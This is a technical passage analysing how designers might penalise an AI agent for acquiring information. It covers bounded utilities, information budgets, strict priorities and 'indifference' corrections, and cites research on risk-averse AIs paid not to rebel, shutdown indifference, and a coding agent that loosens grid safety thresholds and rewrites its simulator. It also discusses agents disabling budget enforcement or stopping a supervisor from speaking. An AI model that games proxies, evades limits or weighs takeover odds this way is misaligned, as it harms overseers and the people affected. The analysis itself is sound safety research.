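The gap between the maximum utility and the agent's expected utility without further information can be larger than the value of that information. Suppose that only route A is open with probability 60%, only route B with probability 30%, and neither with probability 10%. The agent gets utility 1 for taking an open route and 0 otherwise. Without further information, its best choice is route A, which has an expected utility of 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. Perfect information would raise expected utility by only 0.3, to 0.9, because it doesn't help when both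 routes are blocked.

Armstrong and Levinstein's condition that a score near the maximum should be easy to reach limits how much an AI can gain by learning. Designers have some control over this through how they score a task. If a spam filter reliably removes 97% of spam and its utility is the share removed, it can gain at most 0.03. If the designers instead give full marks for anything above 95%, it can gain nothing, and the smallest penalty is enough. Designers can't do this for every task. An AI that has to find a cure for a cancer may expect almost nothing without learning, so it can gain nearly the whole scale. A penalty sure to deter it from learning would have to be close to 1, and would also stop the research.

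B is also what the agent expects in the current task, not its average across tasks. Suppose an agent is certain to succeed in 95% of its tasks and 60% sure in the rest. Learning could then be worth 0.40 in one task out of 20, so a penalty of 0.03 may be too small even though the agent's average is 0.98.

A penalty too small to stop the agent from learning still limits how much it learns. The agent never accepts an expected penalty larger than its room, so with a penalty of c per observation, it makes on average at most (1 − B)/c observations. If B is 0.60 and c is 0.05, that limit is eight, however valuable the package is. The total penalty therefore needs to be free to grow. If the designers capped it at 0.20, the agent could make four observations and then learn everything else without further penalty.

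### Reasons to learn that remain

A bounded utility function limits the gain from information that a penalty has to outweigh, but it doesn't deter learning by itself. If utility is capped at 1, an agent that expects 0.999 can still gain up to 0.001, and it has no reason to turn down information that carries no penalty. It may check its work again and again for an improvement that no person would bother with.

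Bounds on single tasks also add up. An agent that expects a utility of 0.98 out of 1 on each of 1,000 deliveries can gain at most 0.02 on each, or 20 in total. If one observation could prevent all the failures, the penalty for it would have to be 20.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) applies a cap of this kind to an agent that makes paperclips and might tamper with the sensor that counts them. The paper limits the reward in each time step to M, a generous estimate of how many paperclips the agent could make without tampering, such as 5,000. With a discount factor γ, tampering can never be worth more than M/(1 − γ), which is 500,000 when γ is 0.99. The cap doesn't change how much production the agent loses by tampering, so it may be enough to make tampering unattractive.

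The cap also limits how much knowledge can be worth to such an agent. If the agent already makes 4,000 paperclips per step, knowledge can add at most 1,000 per step and 100,000 altogether. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to choose an M that suits the agent's whole lifetime, and suggests an input through which people can update it. Designers using a learning penalty would have to raise it with each increase in M, because knowledge could then be worth more.

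Designers could instead bound the agent's total utility over its lifetime. The total room for improvement then never exceeds 1, but an agent that has already done well has almost nothing left to gain from later tasks.

Several agents can create the same problem. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each one indifferent to what the others do. Suppose 1,000 copies of the delivery agent each make one delivery and share what they learn. If each copy cares about every delivery, one look at the camera is worth up to 1,000 times as much to it as to a copy that cares only about its own delivery.

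### Where to subtract the penalty

Designers often start with an unbounded reward, such as money earned, and turn it into a bounded utility. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10)

The bounded utility function is 0 at a reward of 0, rises steeply at first and then flattens, approaching 1 without reaching it. Suppose that the delivery agent earns a reward of M if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that it fails 40% of the time without the camera and never with it.

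If the designers subtract the penalty after applying f, the agent compares 0.6 · f(M) with f(M) − c. The camera is worth 0.4 · f(M), which is always below 0.4, so a penalty of 0.4 is enough at every reward.

If they subtract it from the reward before applying f, the agent compares 0.6 · f(M) with f(M − c). The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good, makes this comparison easier. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the formula for utility functions of this shape. Here it gives guessing the route a certainty equivalent of

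−10 · ln(0.4 + 0.6 · e^(−M/10))

Looking at the camera gives M − c for sure, so the penalty has to be at least M minus this amount.

| Reward M | Certainty equivalent of guessing | Penalty needed before f | Penalty needed after f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 8.0 | 17 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 991 | 0.40 |

Although utility never exceeds 1, a penalty subtracted before f is applied still has to grow with the reward, because losing part of a large reward barely lowers utility. A penalty of 80 on a reward of 100 leaves the agent with 20, and f(20) is still 0.86, much better than a 60% chance of nearly 1.

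Here the bounded function requires an even larger penalty, 91 at a reward of 100, compared with 40 for an agent that maximised expected reward. Flattening the function makes the agent averse to risk, so it will give up more of its reward to be certain of the rest.

This growth depends on the camera being perfect. If the agent asks the passer-by, who is right 80% of the time, it still has a 20% chance of failing, and failure then gives it a reward of −c. The function f has no lower bound, so negative rewards can lower the agent's utility a great deal. A penalty of about 6.9 is enough to deter the agent from asking, whether the reward is 100 or 1,000. For a source that is wrong once in a thousand times, the penalty needed at a reward of 1,000 is about 60.

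This protection disappears if the designers also bound the function from below by counting every negative reward as 0. An agent that fails after asking is then no worse off than one that fails without asking. The penalty needed to deter it from asking the passer-by becomes 86 at a reward of 100 and 986 at a reward of 1,000.

A hard cap has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose the paperclip agent's reward is its output, capped at 5,000. If the designers subtract the penalty before applying the cap, an agent that makes 8,000 paperclips can take a penalty of 3,000 and still receive the full reward of 5,000. For the bound to limit how large a penalty they need, the designers have to subtract the penalty after applying the bound.

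### The price of a flat scale

A bounded utility function gives large and very large rewards almost the same utility. With the same function, a sure reward of 50 has a utility of 0.993 and a sure reward of 1,000 has a utility of almost exactly 1, so the agent would choose a sure 50 over a 99% chance of 1,000.

This affects which knowledge the penalty blocks. Suppose the agent has a safe job that earns 50, and a phone call would reveal how to earn 1,000 instead. The call would increase its reward by 950, but after applying f it is worth only 0.007. In another task, the agent can earn a reward of 1, and looking at a camera would raise its chance of success from 60% to 100%. Looking would increase its expected reward by 0.4, which is worth 0.038 after applying f. A penalty of 0.01 applied after f therefore stops the agent from making the phone call but lets it look at the camera.

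Designers may want this if they fear what an agent would learn in pursuit of very large rewards, but it is a serious loss if they want the agent to investigate when a lot depends on the answer.

Designers can move the flat part of the scale to larger rewards by replacing the 10 in f with a larger number. With 10,000, the function is nearly straight for rewards up to several hundred, so the agent can tell 50 from 1,000. But the camera's value is then only 0.004 when the package is worth 100, and close to 0.4 when the package is worth a million. A penalty large enough for every package is a hundred times what the package worth 100 requires. Designers who want to preserve differences over a wide range of rewards therefore have to accept a penalty that is either excessive in small tasks or too small in large ones.

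### Stopping at a target

Designers can cap utility at a target reward instead of flattening it gradually. Suppose utility rises in proportion to the reward until the reward reaches 20, and then stays at 1. An agent that is sure of 20 can't gain any more utility, so even the smallest penalty deters it from learning. The next table compares this function with f when the agent already has a sure reward and might learn how to get a much larger one.

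| Sure reward without learning | Room under f | Room with a target of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Up to a sure reward of about 16, the agent with a target has more to gain than the agent without one. Above the target, extra reward has no value to the agent with a target, even if getting it would be easy and harmless.

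The target leaves no room for improvement only if the agent is certain to reach it. An agent that is 99.9% sure could still gain 0.001 by finding out what could go wrong. An agent with a 60% chance of earning 1,000 and a 40% chance of earning nothing has 0.4 of room for improvement under both functions.

An agent can also stop caring in a different sense, by not looking for the best option. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a satisficing agent as one that stops searching once it finds an action whose quality exceeds a set level, its *aspiration*. With an aspiration of 0.95, an agent that finds a plan worth 0.98 accepts it and doesn't look for the remaining 0.02, even if gathering information carries no penalty.

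However, satisficing doesn't favour ignorance. If the first acceptable plan the agent finds involves reading every file on a server, it will take that plan. A penalty c for each observation can exclude such plans. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a plan that includes an observation scores at most 1 − c, so an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 will reject all such plans if c is above 0.05. A maximiser that expects 0.60 without learning would need a penalty of up to 0.40. The satisficing agent needs less because it compares each plan with a fixed standard rather than with its best alternative. But if its best plan without learning is worth 0.60, it finds nothing acceptable, and the designers have to decide what it does in that case.

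Setting the aspiration well also requires knowing enough about the task. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. It proves that with the right aspiration, the agent's total loss compared with always choosing the best option stays finite however often it chooses. Finding that aspiration requires some information about how the rewards are distributed.

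### Risk-averse AIs

A recent safety proposal relies on a utility function of the same shape as f. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AIs so that each extra unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the last. Their ideal is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse it is to risk. Their main example uses an α of 0.01. Such an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources. Developers could therefore pay it modestly not to rebel, even if its goals were bad.

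The proposal concerns deals between people and AIs, but the function also determines how much an AI with it values knowledge. In *risk averse ais*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Thornley points out that a salary worth $800 in total gives the AI a utility of 0.9997. It would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. Suppose its chance is 50% and some piece of knowledge would raise it to 99.9%. If the AI is sure of its salary, the knowledge is worth nothing to it, because it would take the salary either way. An AI that valued every dollar equally would give up almost half the universe for the same knowledge.

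Knowledge that made success certain would be worth 0.0003. A penalty of 0.001 subtracted from utility would still deter the AI, but a fine would have to take all but $800 of what the AI stood to gain. A critic in the same discussion argues that a sufficiently capable AI may take over even if its wants are easy to satisfy, because taking over becomes the most reliable way to secure them. Thornley accepts this, but replies that developers could buy a great deal of useful safety work before AI becomes that capable. The critic's point implies that, without a penalty, the AI would still have a slight reason to acquire the knowledge that would make success certain.

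Developers who pay an AI might also be tempted to fine it for learning by reducing its pay, which would subtract the penalty before the utility function is applied. The fine would have to be about $908 to deter Forethought's example AI from looking at a perfect camera before a delivery worth $1,000, compared with $400 if the AI were not risk-averse.

Forethought also considers an α of 0.000001, which makes the AI close to risk-neutral for gambles of about $1,000, so the fine would again be about $400. With a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance of receiving its pay, this AI would still accept about $3.9 million not to rebel. Milder risk aversion therefore reduces the fine needed in ordinary tasks while still capping the utility of very large gains.

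Forethought says one advantage of this function is that an AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it is. This remains true if the AI pays a fine for learning, but not if designers subtract a penalty from its utility. With an α of 0.01, the next dollar adds only about a twentieth as much utility at a wealth of $300 as at zero, so a fixed penalty on utility deters a richer AI more strongly. Forethought argues that falling marginal utility need not make a rich AI work less hard, because differences in utility reflect only preferences between gambles. But once designers subtract a penalty in the same units, whether the AI learns depends on the size of those differences.

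The function has no lower bound, which can make knowledge very valuable. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with α = 0.01. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. By the formula, that chance lowers its expected utility by about 4.9. If the AI could avoid the risk only by learning something, the knowledge would be worth up to 4.9, and a penalty of 1 would not deter it. An upper bound on utility therefore guarantees that a penalty of 1 is enough only if no outcome has a utility below 0.

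It isn't clear how closely a trained AI would follow any such function. Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models on a written description of a risk-averse character, again with an α of 0.01. The two Gemma models adopted the character readily, and the two Qwen models much less so. In a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble. If an AI behaved as though its α were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the fine needed for the $1,000 delivery would rise from $908 to $991.

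All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That might make an AI less likely to seek knowledge that pays off slowly, although the researchers didn't test this.

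## Can a limit or a strict priority replace the price?

For every penalty so far, the designers have had to choose a number and compare it with the agent's utilities. They could instead set a fixed limit on how much information the agent can acquire, rank ignorance above everything else, or use the agent's own estimate of V to set the penalty.

### A fixed allowance

An *information budget* is a fixed upper limit on how much the agent may learn, whatever the stakes. Learning within the limit carries no penalty. Tuisov sets this objective beside the priced one for search algorithms: an algorithm with a budget minimises its expected loss and has to stop before its costs exceed the budget, while an algorithm that pays a price minimises its expected loss plus λ times its costs. For an agent that learns I nats, the two objectives are:

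- budget: maximise expected utility, subject to I ≤ K
- price: maximise expected utility − λ · I

where K is the budget.

Suppose the delivery agent has a budget of 0.1 nats and can design its own clue, as it could when it paid for each nat. The best clue it can afford leaves it 74% sure of whichever route it takes, up from 60%, so the clue is worth 0.14R. An agent that pays λ per nat becomes 74% sure when 1/(1 + e^(−R/λ)) is 0.74. Solving for λ gives

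λ = R / ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 0.96R

The budget's *shadow price*, or Lagrange multiplier, is the price that would lead the agent to learn the same amount without the budget. It is also the rate at which expected utility would rise if the budget were slightly larger.

| Reward R | Value of what the agent learns | Shadow price per nat | How sure the agent becomes at a fixed price of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
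| 25 | 3.5 | 24 | 74% |
| 100 | 14 | 96 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 956 | over 99.99% |

The shadow price rises in proportion to the stakes in every task of this kind, because an agent learns the same amount when its rewards and the price per nat grow by the same factor. A budget therefore has the same effect as a price tied to the stakes, but the designers don't have to measure the stakes.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) similarly describes a consumer's limited ability to process information as a constraint that binds like a wealth budget and has its own price. The theory treats a machine the same way, as an agent with a finite capacity that its designer chose.

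A budget and a price are interchangeable only when each further unit of information is worth less than the one before. The agent penalized for each percentage point of a passer-by's accuracy acquired either none or all of it, so no price makes it stop at 75%, but a budget of 25 percentage points above chance does.

### What a budget leaves open

The budget limits how much the agent learns, but the gain from learning still grows with the stakes. At a reward of 10,000, the gain from the same 0.1 nats is 1,400. To keep the gain at 3.5, the designers would have to cut the budget to about 0.00014 nats.

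The agent's incentive to get around the limit also grows with the reward R. Full knowledge of the route is worth 0.4R and the permitted clue is worth 0.14R, so an agent that could disable whatever enforces the limit would gain 0.26R. This gain is 6.5 when the reward is 25 and 2,600 when it is 10,000.

Mutual information is an average, so a budget in nats allows the agent to learn a lot occasionally. An agent with only the camera can stay within 0.1 nats by looking on one delivery in seven, chosen at random, and learning exactly which route is open on that delivery. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the best policy under a limit on an expected quantity may have to randomise in this way. Designers who never want the agent to be certain have to cap what it can learn from each result as well as the average.

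An agent gains nothing by leaving part of its information budget unused, so it may use all of it on trivial questions. A penalty of 100 per nat stopped the driver from finding out which door a customer would answer, because the answer was worth so little. With a budget of 0.7 nats, just enough for the answer, the driver asks, because asking carries no penalty. If the designers made the budget that large so that the driver could check a dangerous bridge, it also allows the question about the door.

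If one budget covered many tasks, the agent would have a reason to save, but it would then use the budget where the most is at stake. Suppose it has two deliveries on separate roads, with rewards of 10 and 1,000, and is 60% sure of the route for each. With 0.1 nats for each delivery, it becomes 74% sure of both routes. If it can divide 0.2 nats freely, it uses them all on the larger delivery and becomes 82% sure of that route. Designers who worry most about what the agent learns when the stakes are high should therefore give it a separate budget for each task.

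They also have to enforce the budget, because a learner with limited capacity may not learn a fixed amount. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) derive a test of whether capacity is fixed. If it is, larger rewards may change what a person attends to, but the person could never do better in one task by using the attention they gave to another.

The researchers applied the test to Dean and Neligh's experiment with 49 or 51 red balls. When a correct answer earned 5 points, subjects averaged 3.34 points. They would have averaged 3.55 if they had been as attentive as they were when a correct answer earned 40, so they evidently could have learned more but didn't. Tasks that involved recognising shapes and counting balls gave similar results, while a task on judging angles gave no strong evidence against a fixed capacity. In earlier work by three of the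 same researchers, a machine-learning algorithm trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays also failed the test.

### Putting ignorance first

Under a *strict priority*, less learning always beats more learning, and the task only breaks ties. The delivery agent first compares how many observations each plan involves, and compares expected rewards only if the numbers are equal:

- choosing at once: (0 observations, 0.6R)
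- looking first: (1 observation, R)

The agent chooses at once at every R, because it never compares 0.6R with R. It does so even when the reward follows the St Petersburg gamble and V is infinite. Mathematicians call such a ranking *lexicographic*, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

No single utility number can represent this ranking, because it violates *continuity*, one of the four axioms in the usual argument for expected utility. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be delivering a package worth 1,000 without looking, B delivering one worth 10 without looking, and C looking at the camera. Any gamble with a chance of C, however small, is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than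 B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers that it compares in order. Such preferences can be *non-Archimedean*. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property: enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount. Under a strict priority, no number of successful deliveries outweighs one observation.

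In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) arrive at this design from a different problem. They want a robot that obeys an instruction to shut down, and begin by adding a bonus γ to its utility for obeying. The bonus must exceed any difference in utility possible in the task. If the robot has k tasks, γ must also grow with k, which has no upper limit.

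An infinite bonus for obedience would leave the robot unable to tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2. A lexicographic utility avoids this problem by scoring obedience and task utility separately. The robot puts obedience first, then compares the plans that obey by their task utility.

An infinite learning penalty fails for a similar reason. If every plan carries some chance of learning something, every plan has an infinite expected penalty, so the agent can't distinguish a plan with one observation from a plan with a thousand. Under a strict priority, it chooses the plan with one observation.

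### When every action teaches something

An agent learns something from most actions, and it learns as much about the routes by driving along route A as by using the camera. If the designers count what the agent learns from its own actions, a strict priority makes it rank all its actions by how little it learns from them. Suppose it could deliver the package without finding out whether the package arrived, but would learn 0.001 nats more from the drive than from staying parked. It would stay parked, even if the delivery were worth a billion.

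If learning less takes strict priority, the task matters only when two plans tie on how much the agent learns, and exact ties are rare when designers measure learning on a continuous scale. The agent would give up any amount of reward to learn a little less. It might switch off its own obstacle sensor, or interrupt a supervisor who was about to tell it something.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise this difficulty for other rules. A robot that gives strict priority to "do not kill" may refuse to drive at all, and so never fetch the coffee, because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle because it is relatively clear and designers can model its consequences. A rule against learning is more like the rule against killing, because the agent can break it slightly by doing almost anything.

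The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a common version, in which two options tie if they differ by less than a set tolerance, such as 0.01. People generally find it easier to rank objectives than to give them exact weights, but they must still choose the tolerance, and the paper calls this the method's main disadvantage.

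Comparing options in pairs like this can also send the agent in circles. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 nats and the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Information (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 30 |

Plans 1 and 2 tie on learning, so the agent prefers plan 2 for its reward. For the same reason it prefers plan 3 to plan 2. But plans 1 and 3 differ in learning by more than the tolerance, so it prefers plan 1 to plan 3.

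A fixed threshold avoids the circularity. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) examines a method in which the designer sets a threshold for each objective except the last, and all values beyond it count as equal. If the delivery agent treats anything up to 0.01 nats as no learning, it chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those from which it learns 0.01 nats or less.

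That is the same as an information budget of 0.01 nats, except when no plan stays within the limit. An agent with a hard budget then has no permitted plan, while an agent with a thresholded priority takes the plan from which it learns least. Up to the threshold, the value of learning again grows with the stakes. The best clue that carries 0.01 nats makes the delivery agent 62% sure of its route and is worth about 0.022R, or 22,000 when the reward is a million.

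Raising a risk limit even slightly above zero can change what an agent does. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. With a strict priority for safety or a limit of zero risk, it walks around the region. With a penalty for risk or a limit slightly above zero, it takes a shorter path through the region. The researchers caution that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

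Designers can also use a *slack*, a threshold set relative to the best the agent could do. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". A slack helps if the agent would learn at least 0.05 nats under every available plan. No plan could then meet a fixed threshold of 0.01 nats, so the agent would minimise learning again, whereas a slack of 0.01 nats above the minimum leaves it some choice.

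Either limit must cover the agent's whole plan. If it applied to each action separately, 68 clues of 0.01 nats each could in principle fully reveal the answer about the routes.

It can also be hard to train an agent to follow such a ranking. Tercan and Prabhu found that existing versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, perform poorly on thresholded rankings in a common kind of task, where the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern how it gets there.

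### Cancelling the gain

If the designers charge the agent exactly what it expects to gain from learning, it has no reason to learn at any stakes. The camera is worth 0.4R to the delivery agent, so the charge is 0.4R and the agent compares

- choosing at once: 0.6R
- looking first: R − 0.4R = 0.6R

The rule for setting the penalty is the same whether the package is worth 25 or a million. The penalty also depends on the source. It is 0.2R for the passer-by who is right 80% of the time and zero for the one who is right 55% of the time.

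*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same idea to keep one of an agent's goals from distorting another. Its example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people who are wearing them. If the robot maximises the total reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. A *corrective reward* between the two jobs prevents this. It adds the reward the robot could still have expected from the first job and subtracts the reward it expects from the second. The robot then has no reason to hand out extra wristbands to increase drink sales.

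Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers must calculate these corrections from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. The next table shows why by varying how sure the agent is of route A, while the designers assume it is 60% sure and set the charge at 0.4R.

| How sure the agent is of route A | V for the agent | Net gain from looking | Net gain at R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
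| 50% | 0.5R | 0.1R | 1,000 |
| 55% | 0.45R | 0.05R | 500 |
| 60% | 0.4R | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.35R | −0.05R | −500 |

If the designers underestimate V, the agent has a reason to look, and that reason grows with the stakes. If they overestimate V, the agent has a reason to avoid learning, which can lead it to interfere with other people as well as decline to look. For example, suppose a colleague is about to read the camera feed aloud and the penalty applies however the agent learns. An agent that is 65% sure would give up as much as 500 to stop her.

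Calculating V for a series of observations is fairly easy, provided the designers update the charge as the agent learns. On the sorting line with two junctions, inspecting either junction alone was worth nothing and inspecting both was worth 50. If the designers fix both charges in advance, each is zero, and the agent gains 50 without penalty by inspecting both. If they recalculate after the first inspection, the second is worth 50 and they charge that amount.

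The same method works for any series of observations about a single decision. Each charge equals the expected rise in what the agent can obtain, so on average the charges add up to the whole gain. The designers therefore don't have to work out in advance everything an observation might lead to, a calculation that Tuisov describes as generally intractable. They still need the agent's predictions of what each observation will show, and they have to count every later decision in which the agent could use the result.

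Even a perfect calculation leaves the agent exactly indifferent, so any other incentive can decide what it does. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this for an agent that receives as much for shutting down as it would have earned by carrying on. If avoiding the off-switch is even slightly worse for the agent, it lets people shut it down. If avoiding it is even slightly better, perhaps because the switch's parts have another use, the agent avoids it. If neither is better, the theory doesn't determine what the agent does. Likewise, the delivery agent would look at the camera if the screen were next to a charging point that it had some slight use for.

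Designers can add a margin. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small one for a related weakness, where an agent could delete an exact correction without losing anything. A margin on a learning charge has to make learning slightly worse than not learning, so the charge becomes (1 + ε)V, where ε is a small positive number. This is a stake-relative penalty that measures the stakes by the value of the particular observation, with α just above 1.

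The size of ε depends on how much the designers might underestimate V. With a 10% margin, a penalty meant for an agent that is 60% sure rises from 0.4R to 0.44R. This also deters an agent that is 57% sure, but not one that is 55% sure. To deter an agent that thinks the two routes are equally likely, the margin has to exceed 25%.

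## Is there a penalty that blocks dangerous learning and leaves the agent useful?

An agent never incurs a penalty that successfully deters it from learning, but it loses the value of the knowledge. The delivery agent gives up 0.4R by not looking at the camera, and 0.4R is also the smallest penalty that keeps it from looking. An agent therefore loses the most by not learning in the tasks that need the largest penalty.

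Once a penalty is sufficient, raising it loses no more reward in that task. At a reward of 25, a penalty of 11 and a penalty of a million both lose 10. The harm from an oversized penalty comes in the other tasks it covers, where the designers would have been happy for the agent to look. When rewards followed the 1/R rule up to a million, a penalty large enough for every task would have lost 40% of all rewards. Half of that loss would have come from the 0.1% of tasks with a reward above 1,000.

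### Knowledge that helps the agent and harms the designers

These losses are losses to the designers only if the agent wants what they want. Suppose route B, when it is the open one, crosses a farmer's field, and driving there does damage d that the agent's reward leaves out. Without the camera the agent never takes route B. With the camera it takes route B 40% of the time, so its looking is worth 0.4(R − d) to the designers. At a reward of 25:

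| Damage d | V for the agent | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −30 |

Good's theorem assumes that the same utility function picks the act and judges the result, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the designers here.

Designers who knew about the field would include it in the reward, but more often they only suspect that something is missing. If they think the reward omits damage d with probability π, looking is worth 0.4(R − πd) to them on average. A fixed penalty of 0.4πd then makes the agent look exactly when looking benefits them on average. With a 10% chance of damage of 1,000, that penalty is 40, and the agent looks when the reward exceeds 100. So if the possible damage is the same in every task, the designers want the agent to look when the reward is high enough to outweigh a fixed penalty.

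This no longer holds if the damage grows with the reward. Suppose the possible damage is 20 times the reward, again with a probability of 10%. However large the reward is, looking then leaves the designers worse off by 0.4R on average, and only a penalty that grows with R prevents the agent from looking. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what the agent might do with its knowledge, and that can't be determined from V.

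A general penalty also blocks or allows knowledge according to how much the agent gains from it, which may have little to do with how dangerous the knowledge is. Suppose the camera is worth 10 to the agent, and the inspectors' rota, which would let it cut corners unseen, is worth 8. A penalty of 9 blocks the rota and allows the camera. But if the rota is worth 12, every penalty that blocks it also blocks the camera. Scaling the penalty with the stakes doesn't help, because both values grow with the stakes too. The designers would have to set a separate penalty for learning the rota, and they can do that only for dangers they have thought of.

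A general penalty also blocks some learning that would make the agent safer. Suppose the delivery agent knows that only route B is open, that the reward is 200, and that crossing the field has a 10% chance of doing damage of 1,000. This time it counts the damage as a loss. Driving across without asking has an expected utility of 100, so the agent would drive. If it could ask the farmer first, it would stay off the field when the damage was real, and its expected utility would be 180. Asking is therefore worth 80, so a penalty of 100 per observation stops the agent from asking, and it drives across with a 10% chance of ruining the field.

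An agent whose reward ignores the field is even easier to deter. The farmer's answer is worth nothing to it, so the smallest penalty stops it from asking. A general penalty first stops the agent from learning about things its objective gives no weight to, including anything the designers forgot to put in.

### Limiting what a capable agent can do

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with mistaken objectives more generally. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that constraining its capabilities by the right amount prevents this while still letting it produce something of value.

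In the model, the designers' true reward function gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment but not this function. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a *proxy*, an approximation of the true function built from limited information about it.

Marklund and his co-authors call a result catastrophic if the true reward falls below a threshold T, set somewhere between what two kinds of policy achieve. The first is the best *uninformed policy*, one that reflects no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the policy of a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function. This agent rearranges the world to suit a goal nobody has, and they expect the true reward to end up near zero, far below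 what the best uninformed policy achieves.

Their first theorem bounds how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if a capable agent is to reach T. The bound is

[T · ln(T/ε) + (1 − T) · ln((1 − T)/(1 − ε))] / p

Here ε is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary function, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent brings it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these probabilities. With T at 0.5 and ε at 0.001, the numerator is about 2.8 nats, or four bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers have to convey about four billion bits.

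In this example, nearly all of the requirement comes from p. Any single safe outcome the designers describe will probably be unattainable, so they need a long list of alternatives. The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and simulation tests passed, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

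The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the environment makes attainable. An agent that learns one outcome is terrible therefore learns nothing about the reward of a nearly identical one, whereas people's preferences over similar outcomes are related. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same reward, but still assume that the groups are independent of each other, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. It is therefore uncertain how large the information requirement is for a realistic agent.

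The second result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns the constraint. The agent now chooses a set of probabilities P over policies, and maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P, P₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small λ means a tight constraint. Dividing by λ turns this into a price of 1/λ for each nat by which the agent departs from its default behaviour. Averaged over environments, the divergence is at least as large as the mutual information between the environment and the agent's policy. So the price limits how far the agent's behaviour can reflect what it knows. The agent in the model has the knowledge already and pays for acting on it, whereas a learning penalty applies when it finds something out.

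The theorem states that for any limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than every uninformed policy. It requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies will not all do equally well. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. As λ rises from zero, the agent shifts towards policies that score higher on the proxy, and the true reward rises at first because the noise has no systematic direction.

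The theorem doesn't show a designer how to find the right amount of penalty, since it doesn't give a value for λ, the size of the improvement or the width of the safe range. It also relies on a proxy chosen in the proof, and a real designer's proxy may have systematic errors.

An example shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose an agent has 1,001 plans and by default picks one at random. Of these, 500 are good, with a true reward and a proxy reward of 1, and 500 achieve nothing, with both rewards at 0. The last plan exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a true reward of −1. The table gives the agent's average true reward when the exploit's proxy reward is 2 and when it is 4.

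| λ | Price per nat (1/λ) | Exploit scores 2 | Exploit scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.79 | −0.99 |
| 8 | 0.125 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

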